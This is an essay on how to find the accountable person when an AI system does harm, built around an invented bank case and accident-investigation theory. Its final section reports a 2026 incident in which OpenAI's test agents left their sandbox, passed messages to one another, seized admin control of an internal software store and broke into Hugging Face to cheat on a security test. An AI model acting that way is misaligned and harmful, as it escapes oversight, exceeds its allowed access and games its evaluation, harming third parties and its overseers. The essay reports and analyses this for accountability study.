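# Who could have said no: finding the accountable person when an AI system does harm

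## What the principle says and the words it needs

When an AI system does harm, somebody has to work out which person should answer for it. Courts, accident investigators and political theorists have long faced the same problem in large organisations, where dozens of people may have contributed to one decision. AI adds a system between the people and the harm that acts partly on its own, sometimes in ways its makers did not foresee. One way to find the responsible person is to trace the human decisions that led to the harm and look for somebody who could have said no.

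In an invented case, a bank uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to look for money laundering. In June the agent closes the account of a house painter whose customers pay him in cash. He has done nothing wrong, his rent payment fails, and he wants to know who did this. Four people had each approved a step that led to the closure. In January a director approved the purchase of the agent. In March an analyst tested it and signed the results. In April the head of fraud operations gave it permission to close accounts without a phone call to the customer. On the day of the closure, a reviewer with several hundred cases in her queue clicked "approve" on the painter's case.

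The principle is to start at the harm, trace the decisions back, and stop at the first person who had the power to refuse. The decision chain consists of the human and automated decisions that led from buying the agent to closing the account. A decision point is a place in the chain where events could have changed course.

The principle is informal and has no single recognised author. Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist and bioethicist, proposes something close to it in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026). He wants every agent to have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised what the agent may do and who can switch it off without penalty. Each of the agent's actions should be traceable to that person, so that anyone can ask who authorised it and who could have prevented it. His example is an agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh,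 a volunteer who maintains the programming library Matplotlib, after Shambaugh rejected its code. The agent's owner later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight. Schiavi would have the accountable person named before anything goes wrong, whereas the principle is for the more common situation in which nobody was named and the search begins afterwards.

### The parts of the power to refuse

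The principle depends on what counts as the power to refuse. To have had that power, a person needed authority, meaning the recognised right to approve or stop the decision. They also needed enough knowledge and time to judge it. A refusal from them must also have been enough to stop it.

In the bank case, the search starts with the reviewer and works backward. She had the authority to reject a closure, which would have kept the account open, but she had about twenty seconds for each case, and her screen showed a risk score without the deposits behind it. The head of fraud operations comes before her in the chain. She had read the test report, which recorded that the agent often mistook tradespeople paid in cash for launderers. She also had two weeks to decide, and the agent could not have closed any account without her permission, so the search stops with her. The analyst, further back,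 knew the fault better than anyone but had no right to delay the launch. The director had that right and months to use it, but he bought the agent before anyone had tried it on the bank's customers.

If the director had told the head of fraud operations that the agent would start work in April whatever she signed, her refusal would have changed nothing, even though she would still have had her title, the report and her two weeks. The search for the accountable person would then move from her to the director, who would have made a second decision by giving that order.

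The requirement of knowledge is easy to abuse, because if ignorance were always an excuse, a manager could avoid blame by leaving reports unread. In *Designing Responsibility*, an essay on large organisations, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake still cannot plead ignorance if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. On this reading the director is not fully excused, since anyone who buys a tool for closing accounts can expect it to close some of them wrongly, and he could have made the purchase conditional on a test.

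Pressure raises a similar difficulty. According to Thompson, officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the range of options in front of them. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, but still makes a choice. An investigator has to establish which alternatives were realistically open. Refusing is a more realistic alternative for someone who would lose a bonus than for someone who would lose a career.

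### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People use these three words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, and scholars mix them up too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often confuse responsibility with liability. The painter's case shows how the three differ.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, with or without personal fault. The bank might owe the painter compensation even if every employee had behaved well. Responsibility is the connection between a person and an outcome that makes it fair to praise or blame them for it. The head of fraud operations is responsible because she knew about the fault and went ahead. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues,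 2022) takes its account from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify what happened to a "forum". The forum, which might be a regulator, a court or an oversight committee, asks questions, passes judgment and may impose sanctions.

The person who answers to the forum need not be the person at fault. Cooper and colleagues list other grounds for choosing someone, including wealth, the ability to give an explanation and a senior position in the organisation. A regulator could therefore summon the bank's director over a permission his subordinate granted.

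Philosophers disagree about whether people can be accountable for something they are not responsible for. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) sets out both positions. One prominent view is that they cannot. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, held that people may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did, even if they were not responsible for it themselves. Her view is attractive for AI because it gives the painter somebody to question even if nobody is to blame. But it also allows an organisation to appoint someone to answer who never had a say in anything, and the test of power to refuse guards against that.

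Accountability also depends on who is asking. Lechterman cites the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Something similar could be true of the painter's bank, where the head of fraud operations might report on the agent to the board every month while the painter gets a form letter.

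### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to the difficulty of holding anyone to account for an outcome to which many people contributed. He was writing about government, where many officials shape each policy. People usually respond by assigning responsibility according to place in the hierarchy or by holding the whole group responsible, but he thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed to judge each person separately, by a causal criterion and a volitional one. In his later wording, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The power to refuse is close to a checklist for the volitional criterion. Its conditions of knowledge and time cover ignorance, and its conditions of authority and effective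 refusal cover compulsion.

Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Teams and companies build software from parts that different people wrote. She counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and licence terms that let companies own software without being liable for it. A bank employee who tells the painter that "the system flagged you" is blaming the computer. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited the four barriers for machine learning.

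The problem of many hands also complicates the requirement that a refusal take effect. The analyst could say that if he had not signed the test results, a colleague would have. Thompson rejects this excuse because everyone else could use it too, and then nobody would be responsible. When a superior overrides a refusal, the superior takes over the decision, but an investigator should not excuse someone who acted merely because an equally placed colleague would have done the same.

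Cases are harder when the parts of the power to refuse belong to different people. Thompson observes that those who knew of a defect may not have had the power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known, "though usually they should have known". In the extreme case, now called a responsibility vacuum, a decision is carried out although nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance, with a stated duty to watch how the organisation works and recommend changes, so that it is clear whom to blame next time. He admits the irony that this involves still more people. However, Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call conclusions that individual responsibility falls short "too quick" and trace them mainly to a faulty method of analysis.

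Thompson's work also shows why the first person found to have had the power to refuse may not be the most blameworthy. He writes that an oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the managers and workers on the rig, yet still count as one of its most important causes if his failures were a dereliction of duty. Walking back from the harm sets the order in which to search for people who could have refused. How to divide blame among them is a separate question about degrees of responsibility.

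### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make it common for the search for a responsible person to find nobody. He begins from the condition that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary machines, because the operating manual gives the user control. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns the house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

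Learning machines do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that steers by remembering which kinds of terrain were easy to cross, and that falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to assume responsibility for them, and these cases make up the responsibility gap. Adding a human supervisor often does not help, because the machine may have better information than the supervisor or work too fast to follow. One of his examples is a program used to diagnose lung cancer because no experienced pathologist is available.

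Matthias's argument is strong for a machine's single act and weaker for the decision to use the machine. Nobody at the bank chose to close the painter's account in particular, but the head of fraud operations did choose to let the agent close accounts. Matthias allows in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly warning of the dangers. He also says that society could decline to use such machines, and then dismisses this option as unrealistic. That may be fair for a whole society, but it is much less convincing for one bank deciding whether to grant one permission. Wherever somebody could have refused to deploy a system, much of the gap closes. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. The gap remains where using the machine was reasonable and it did harm anyway.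 Matthias notes in his 2004 article that society already spreads the cost of accidents without personal fault through taxes and insurance.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite error is to settle on an accountable person too soon. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zones in cars, which absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

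Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge the operators relied on misled them. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The operators controlled the pumps but lacked the knowledge to use them well, so an investigator who applied the principle would look beyond them, at least as far as the managers.

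Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, is less clear-cut. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Elish grants that the crew had enough information to recover. Yet the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and the design of the controls kept each from feeling what the other was doing. American aviation rules make the pilot in command the "final authority" over the flight, but this formal authority doesn't give a pilot the skill needed to take over suddenly.

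Such misplaced blame does not follow every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the public heard of it nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already taken place. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, which is a reason to doubt that the first person blamed in the news is the one responsible.

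The usual remedy for a responsibility gap is to keep a human "in the loop", so that a person approves what the machine does. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out that this can create a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator unfairly absorbs blame and liability. The bank's reviewer is in that position. An essay on AIhub adds that the person in the crumple zone also does the unnoticed corrective work that prevents most failures, and that the AI gets the credit for it. Each wrongful closure that the reviewer caught in her twenty seconds would make the agent look more reliable.

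### How organisations break the link

Dan Davies, an economist and former banking regulator, ties accountability to power more tightly than Nissenbaum does. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he states what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it (quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*). Taken strictly, this would excuse a director who has to answer for a subordinate's act but could not have changed it. The law is a better guide to whom we can fairly blame than to whom we can ask for an explanation.

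The main subject of Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* is the accountability sink, his term for an arrangement in which a decision has no identifiable human owner. According to the publisher's summary, the organisation has often handed the decision to a rule book or a set of standard procedures. To work, a sink has to stop the reaction of the person affected from reaching the people who run the system. A Working Library gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff. A guest arrives to find the room unready, and the clerk can offer a voucher but not a room. The guest cannot reach the executive who made the cut. The painter who telephones his bank may likewise reach a polite employee who can read out the policy but cannot reopen the account.

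Davies told Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025) that he set out to write about how terrible all this was, but then "got an attack of intellectual honesty" that delayed the book by about a year. A modern economy cannot run if someone must be personally accountable for every decision, and in some places nobody would want it to. A judge, for example, ought to follow the written law rather than private prejudice. So a decision that nobody owns does not prove that anyone was avoiding responsibility. In his newsletter post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies says that managers build some sinks to protect themselves, while others result from making decisions on an industrial scale.

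The same post raises a problem for anyone tracing a chain back from a harm. Drawing on a book by Bovens and Paul 't Hart, Davies lists explanations of the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster of 1986. People at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, disregarded warnings about rubber seals in cold weather. Thiokol and the space agency NASA communicated badly about the risk. NASA, which used to cancel a launch over any concern, now went ahead unless someone could identify a specific danger. Competition for budgets pushed the agency to keep to its schedule. All of these explanations can be true together, and where an investigator stops depends partly on whom they want to find. The principle at least makes the stopping place explicit, so anyone who disputes the answer can point to the authority, knowledge, time or effect that the chosen person lacked.

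## How to draw a decision chain and test each person in it

Neither the principle nor the method for applying it has an official version, but each of the investigator's steps below has a counterpart in accident investigation, law or philosophy.

1. Fix the harm, by stating what happened, to whom and when.
2. List the decision points in time order, including the system's own decisions and people's failures to act.
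3. Record who took each decision and what they knew at the time.
4. Apply the but-for test to each person, by asking whether the harm would have happened if they had acted differently.
5. Starting with the person closest to the harm, check each part of the power to refuse, and move back until someone has all of them.

The wording of the harm largely determines who belongs in the chain. Porter and colleagues at the University of York point out that the more generally people describe an event, the harder it is to find a particular person responsible for it. If the harm is the closure of the painter's account in June, the reviewer is in the chain. If it is the wrongful closure of two hundred tradespeople's accounts since April, the reviewer handled only a few of them, and the investigator has to add whoever read the early complaints and left the agent running.

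A missing decision point can put the blame on the wrong person. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives an example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In 1994 American forces shot down one of their own army helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq. According to the official report, the helicopter's pilots had not switched to the zone's radio frequency, so they seemed partly at fault. The report left out that the American commander had exempted helicopters from the rule, so the pilots were following orders.

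The list also has to include what the agent did. Porter and colleagues mark a machine's decisions with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones, because they hold that a machine can cause a harm but cannot be morally or legally responsible for it. An investigator who reaches a decision marked with an asterisk has to keep following the chain to look for a responsible person.

For the painter's account, the finished record looks like this.

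| Decision | What the person knew | Would a refusal have kept the account open? | What the person lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: the director buys the agent | Nothing about its errors | Yes | Test results, though he could have asked for a trial |
| March: the analyst signs the test results | That the agent often mistook cash-paid tradespeople for launderers | No | Authority to delay the launch |
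| April: the head of fraud operations lets the agent close accounts without a phone call | What the analyst had found | Yes | Nothing |
| June: the reviewer approves the closure | A risk score | Yes | Time, and a view of the deposits |

The third column is the but-for test, and its result depends on what the investigator imagines the person doing instead. The analyst could not have stopped the launch by refusing to sign, but he might have stopped it by telephoning the director at home. It is fair to consider only actions that the person had the authority to take and could reasonably have thought of. Otherwise, almost anyone at the bank could have saved the account by some extraordinary means.

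The but-for test also fails when more people agree to something than the decision required. Suppose a committee of three, deciding by majority, had voted 3–0 to let the agent close accounts, instead of the head of fraud operations making that decision. Changing any one vote would not have changed the result, so under the but-for test no member counts as a cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test to fix this problem, and Porter and colleagues adopt it. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Any two votes were enough to let the agent start, and neither vote in a pair would have been enough alone, so every member of the committee counts as a cause.

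### The chain as a control structure

Leveson arranges the same people by who controls whom, with the most powerful people and organisations at the top. Each level controls the one below through orders, permissions or settings, and receives feedback from it. At the bank, the director controls the head of fraud operations, who controls the agent through its permissions, while the reviewer controls it one case at a time. Test reports and complaints should travel back up. Unlike a plain list of decisions, a control diagram would reveal that complaints never reach the head of fraud operations, because one of its arrows would be missing.

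Engineers use the diagram before an accident in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) summarises the method in four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of what they can control. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, they look for unsafe control actions, which are things a controller might do, fail to do or do at the wrong time that would create a hazard. Fourth, they work out how each one could happen, for instance because feedback never arrives or the controller has a wrong model of the system. For example, letting the agent close accounts while it still confuses cash payments with laundering is an unsafe control action. It could happen if the head of fraud operations saw only the agent's overall accuracy.

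CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the same ideas after an accident. The analyst starts with the physical events and moves up the structure, asking at each level why the level above did not prevent the failure. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* has the analyst record each controller's safety responsibilities and unsafe actions, along with the circumstances and mistaken beliefs behind those actions.

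The course examines the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, using an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft, instead of runway 22. They had not checked their compass heading against the runway, and they had broken the rule against idle conversation while taxiing. The airport was under construction, and their chart no longer matched the taxiways. The airport had faxed a local notice to Comair, but Comair did not include it in the crew's flight papers. A single tired controller was handling both tower and radar, and he cleared the flight for take-off while it waited at the wrong runway. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration wanted two controllers on duty, but they had said so only verbally and had not checked that it was done.

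The crew and the controller could each have stopped the take-off, but neither knew that the aircraft was on the wrong runway. Under the principle, this does not automatically excuse them, since both could have checked, but the investigator also goes on to examine the officials, who had the authority and plenty of time to require a second controller. CAST already supplies most of what the fifth step needs. The responsibilities show who had authority, the mistaken beliefs show what people knew, and the circumstances show how much time and attention they had. The diagram helps show whether a refusal would have taken effect.

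### Leveson's case against the root cause

CAST has a different purpose. The MIT course teaches that "blame is for the courts" and gets in the way of understanding an accident. Leveson also rejects the search for a single root cause, because an investigator can always go one step further back. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she writes that investigators may stop because they have reached a familiar kind of event, something they know how to correct, a gap in the evidence, or a politically acceptable explanation. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen suggested that they so often settle on operators because it is hard to keep tracing causes "through" a human. A draft NASA procedure, which Leveson cites, defined a root cause as the first action or omission that policy, practice or individual compliance could have controlled. Looking for someone who could have refused is much the same kind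 of stopping rule.

She shows the danger with the DC-10 airliner. In 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely. Investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended design changes, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and decided it only needed to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. In 1974 the same thing happened near Paris and killed 346 people. This is strong evidence against blaming the nearest person but weaker evidence against the principle, because an improperly closed door could look closed from outside. The handler therefore lacked the knowledge to refuse, and an investigator following the principle would have moved on to the designers.

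The principle is harder to apply to the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates. The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without a safety disk in place, although the company's lawyers argued that somebody had let the water in deliberately. Inserting the disk was the maintenance department's job, and managers had abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. They had also switched off the refrigeration unit to save money, then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C so that it would not sound. Two years earlier, a safety audit had listed leaking valves and washing without the disk. In Leveson's account, a series of decisions, rather than any particular one, made the plant so dangerous that any slight error could set off a disaster.

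An investigator could still find people at Bhopal who had the power to refuse, such as whoever switched off the refrigeration. The chemical engineer in charge of the unit did refuse, in a sense, by resigning a year before the leak in protest at falling safety standards. The company replaced him with an electrical engineer, and conditions did not change. Leveson's argument shows that naming someone does not make the next accident less likely, not that nobody should answer for these decisions. If the painter's bank dismissed its head of fraud operations but left the agent's permission in place, it would soon close another customer's account in the same way.

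Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a Dutch linear model that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses without a human approving each one, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They spoke to developers and users, carried out the analyses themselves, and then wrote a guideline. They found that STPA's steps still applied to AI but needed adjusting for systems that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complex outputs. One benefit they list is a traceable chain of accountability from each harm to the people who could mitigate it. However, they drew their chains in advance and did not test them on an accident. Someone who could have mitigated a harm may also have had no authority to stop the system.

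### Four kinds of responsibility

A person can be part of the chain without being guilty of anything. Porter and colleagues' *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* separates four senses of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A person is causally responsible if they were one of the causes of an event, and they have role-responsibility if their position gives them a task or duty. The third sense is legal liability. The fourth, moral responsibility, comes in two degrees. An event is attributable to a person if they helped to cause it without compulsion or ignorance, which are roughly Thompson's conditions. That person also deserves blame if they fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

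In this scheme, people are liable or morally responsible for a harm only if they caused it, but causing it is not enough to make them either. The same is true of having a duty. Porter and colleagues therefore object to UNESCO's recommendation that responsibility for AI-based decisions should "always" fall on people according to their role. A system can do harm even when everyone performed their role properly.

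They also propose that, for a role to be fair, its duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the person's other duties. For example, they think it unrealistic to expect someone to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. The bank reviewer's duty is not achievable, because she cannot examine a customer's finances in twenty seconds. She was a cause of the closure and it was her job to prevent it, but it would be unfair to blame her for failing at a job that nobody could do. Whoever designed her job may therefore belong in the chain.

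### Measuring how much a choice mattered

These tests treat causation as all or nothing. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a way to measure it by degree. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a person's choice alone decided the outcome, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Someone whose choice was not a cause scores 0.

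For example, if a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of his six voters scores 1, because any of them could have reversed the result by switching. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one more vote could reverse the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

Suppose that any of the four people at the bank could have blocked the agent alone. Nothing else would have to change for that person's decision to be decisive, so k is 0 and all four score 1. According to the table, though, the analyst had no veto, so the analyst scores 0 and the other three score 1. In the committee that voted 3–0, a single vote against would still have left a majority in favour. One colleague would have to switch first, so k is 1 and each member scores 1/2.

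Each person is scored separately, so the scores can add up to more than 1. Four people with vetoes score 1 each, and if one of them had lost his veto, the others would still score 1. On a committee that decides by majority, the bank could lower everyone's score by adding members who all vote the same way. The method therefore reduces a person's score because someone else would have done it anyway, an excuse Thompson rejected. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note that American courts often ignore such reductions. If two people throw rocks at the same moment and either rock would have broken a $100 bottle, each thrower scores 1/2, but if one of them has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

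The measure can also hide differences between people. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), the third of three players could have changed the outcome together with either of the other two. All three score 1/2, although the third belonged to both pairs. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, instead divides a total according to how often each player makes the difference when the players join in random order. It gives the third player 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. For four people with separate vetoes it gives 1/4 each, which suits a court that has to divide a bill. But *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that in shared work the Shapley value may put more blame on those who contributed more to the task. Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites some evidence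 from psychology that Chockler and Halpern's simpler measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

Responsibility in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge by defining a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before acting. To calculate it, an investigator lists the situations the person thought possible, multiplies the probability of each by the person's degree of responsibility in it, and adds up the results.

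Suppose the reviewer's screen had shown an alert that the agent might have mistaken a tradesman for a launderer, and she believed there was a 10% chance that the alert was real. If it was real, approving the closure would harm an innocent customer, and her degree of responsibility for that harm would be 1. If it was false, no innocent customer would be harmed, and the figure would be 0. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.1. If the alert turns out to be real, her degree of responsibility is 1, but her degree of blame is still 0.1 because it depends on what she believed when she approved the closure. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

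The investigator can calculate a person's degree of blame from what they believed or from what they should have believed. Suppose the head of fraud operations had not read the test report and put the chance of wrongful closures at 2%, when a reader of the report would have put it at 60%. Her degree of blame would be 0.02 on the first basis and 0.6 on the second. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. They note that a lawyer would argue for the second basis if the danger was well documented. The formula cannot show which basis to use. By design, it also leaves out the person's intentions and the alternatives they had. The reviewer's blame is 0.1 whether checking the alert would have taken a one-minute phone call or a week's work.

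### Why the nearest person?

In a chain where each person could have vetoed the decision, everyone scores 1, so the scores give no reason to single out the person nearest the harm. Singling out that person needs a separate justification, and there are two possible ones in law.

The older one comes from *Davies v Mann*, an English case of 1842. Davies had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it on a public road, where Mann's wagon came downhill at a "smartish pace" and killed it. At the time, a claimant whose carelessness had contributed to an accident normally recovered nothing, but the court let Davies recover because Mann's driver could have avoided the donkey by taking proper care. Lawyers came to call this the doctrine of last clear chance, under which the person with the final opportunity to prevent the harm bears the loss, even if somebody else was careless earlier.

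The doctrine fits the bank's reviewer only in part. She had the last chance to keep the account open, but not a clear one, because she could not see the deposits and had no time to ask for them. Mann's driver, by contrast, needed only to look at the road. The doctrine was also meant only to help careless claimants, who would otherwise have recovered nothing under the existing rule. It did not free one careless defendant from liability because another had acted later. It lost most of its use once courts could divide damages, which English courts could do from 1945 and courts in most American states could do later.

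An example from Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, which Chockler and Halpern discuss, supports stopping at the nearest person when that person knowingly chose the harm. One man drops a lit cigarette near a forest, and as the fire is dying another deliberately pours oil on it. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the forest to burn down. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the first man may also be a cause if the second would not have acted without seeing the fire. A reviewer clicking through a queue has not knowingly chosen the harm, so the example does not support stopping at the reviewer.

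The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a different basis in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He held that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. One way is to make the cheapest cost avoider pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the least expense. Suppose the reviewer handles 300 cases a day. Careful review, at ten minutes each, would take 50 hours a day. The head of fraud operations could have required a five-minute phone call before the agent closed a cash-paid tradesperson's account. If there were twenty such cases a day, the calls would take less than two hours. She is by far the cheaper cost avoider, although she is further from the harm.

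Calabresi's test therefore does not generally support choosing the "nearest" person. It can even point to the victim, here the painter, if he could have avoided the harm by asking his customers to pay by card. The test may be acceptable for deciding who bears a loss, but it is a poor way to identify who did wrong.

Both defences face the same objection. People closer to the harm know more about the particular case but have less authority and less time. The director had months and could have cancelled the whole project, but he had never heard of the painter. The reviewer could see the painter's name, but she had twenty seconds and authority over only one account. Last clear chance favours people near the harm, who can see the case, while the cheapest cost avoider is often near the start of the chain, where people have time. In the bank's chain, the head of fraud operations happens to have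 enough knowledge, authority and time, but another chain might have no such person in the middle.

A person can refuse a general permission without knowing whom it will hurt, as the head of fraud operations could have done, so the objection is weaker than it looks. She could not have saved the painter's account while letting the agent close others, though the reviewer in principle could have.

A more modest reason to begin with the nearest person is that the but-for test is more reliable there. If the reviewer had rejected the closure, the account would have stayed open that day, but if the director had refused to buy the agent in January, the bank might have bought a similar one in February. Each step further back requires guessing what more people would have chosen. This justifies the order of the search. When two people both had full power to refuse, it also gives some reason to hold the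 later person accountable rather than the earlier one, though it does not show that the earlier one is innocent.

### Too many responsible people

If so many people in a chain can be responsible, the worry that AI leaves nobody responsible may be mistaken. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, and that the difficulty is deciding what to do with them all.

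His argument depends on moral answerability, a weaker notion than blame. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. He adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation and an assurance that he took care.

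Kiener then replaces the lorry with a self-driving vehicle. Carol's software speeds the vehicle up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear road, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither fault would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan both contributed and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. In a real case, many of the engineers, testers, regulators and executives who contributed must answer for it too. Kiener adopts the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view that a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. On this view each member of the bank's committee is fully answerable for the agent's permission, whereas Chockler and Halpern would give each of them 1/2.

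Kiener excludes people who merely stood ready to bring about the harm if others had not. Suppose the director had privately resolved to overrule any refusal, but the head of fraud operations granted the permission when first asked. That resolve would not make the director answerable, because he never had to act on it, but he would still have to answer for buying the agent.

When many people are responsible for a harm, an organisation cannot in practice make them all answer, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The principle partly resolves this problem, because the power to refuse is a reason to choose one person over another. Kiener leaves room for this by allowing that people with more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. The painter could start with the head of fraud operations and still question the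 director.

Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can reply that Kiener is answering a different question. Matthias asked who controlled the machine well enough to be at fault, and the example of a blameless lorry driver does not settle that. Kiener responds that once people reliably explain themselves to those they have harmed, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, except where the explanations reveal a fault. This will satisfy some victims more than others. If thirty people each explained to the painter that they had taken reasonable care, he might conclude that nobody was going to fix anything.

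Kiener also suggests that people can volunteer to answer for harm, which removes the injustice of singling them out. The head of fraud operations could have announced in April that she would answer for every account the agent closed. But a manager could pressure a junior employee into making the same announcement, even though the employee could not have stopped the closures.

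## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software, and they searched Hugging Face's systems for ways to cheat on it. OpenAI had meant to confine them to a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

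An investigator has to look beyond the agents for a person who could have refused. Most of the evidence comes from the technical report OpenAI published on the incident. The timeline below draws on that report and marks the agents' actions with an asterisk, following Porter and colleagues' method of separating machine decisions from human ones.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another* |
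| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet*; an internal team notices internet access that the rules forbid |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of an internal software store* |
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under the agents' activity*; responders take it offline and repair it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
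| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and rebuild their message board* |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face* |
| 19 July | After another alert, responders begin stopping the tests |

### The warnings in May and June

The agents' message board began as notes in the software store, a service that supplied packages for their work. Some agents' tasks depended on files they could not reach, so they left requests there for other agents to find. OpenAI says that around 26 May "an internal team" saw an agent using the board and instances of disallowed internet access. It does not say which team this was, whether its members told anyone, or whether they had the authority to pause a training run.

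The team had some of the necessary knowledge. Its members could see that an agent was online when it should have been offline, even if they didn't understand what the agents were writing to each other. Even if they had no right to pause anything, they could have reported what they saw. They may have done so, in which case the investigator would want to know who received the report and did not act on it.

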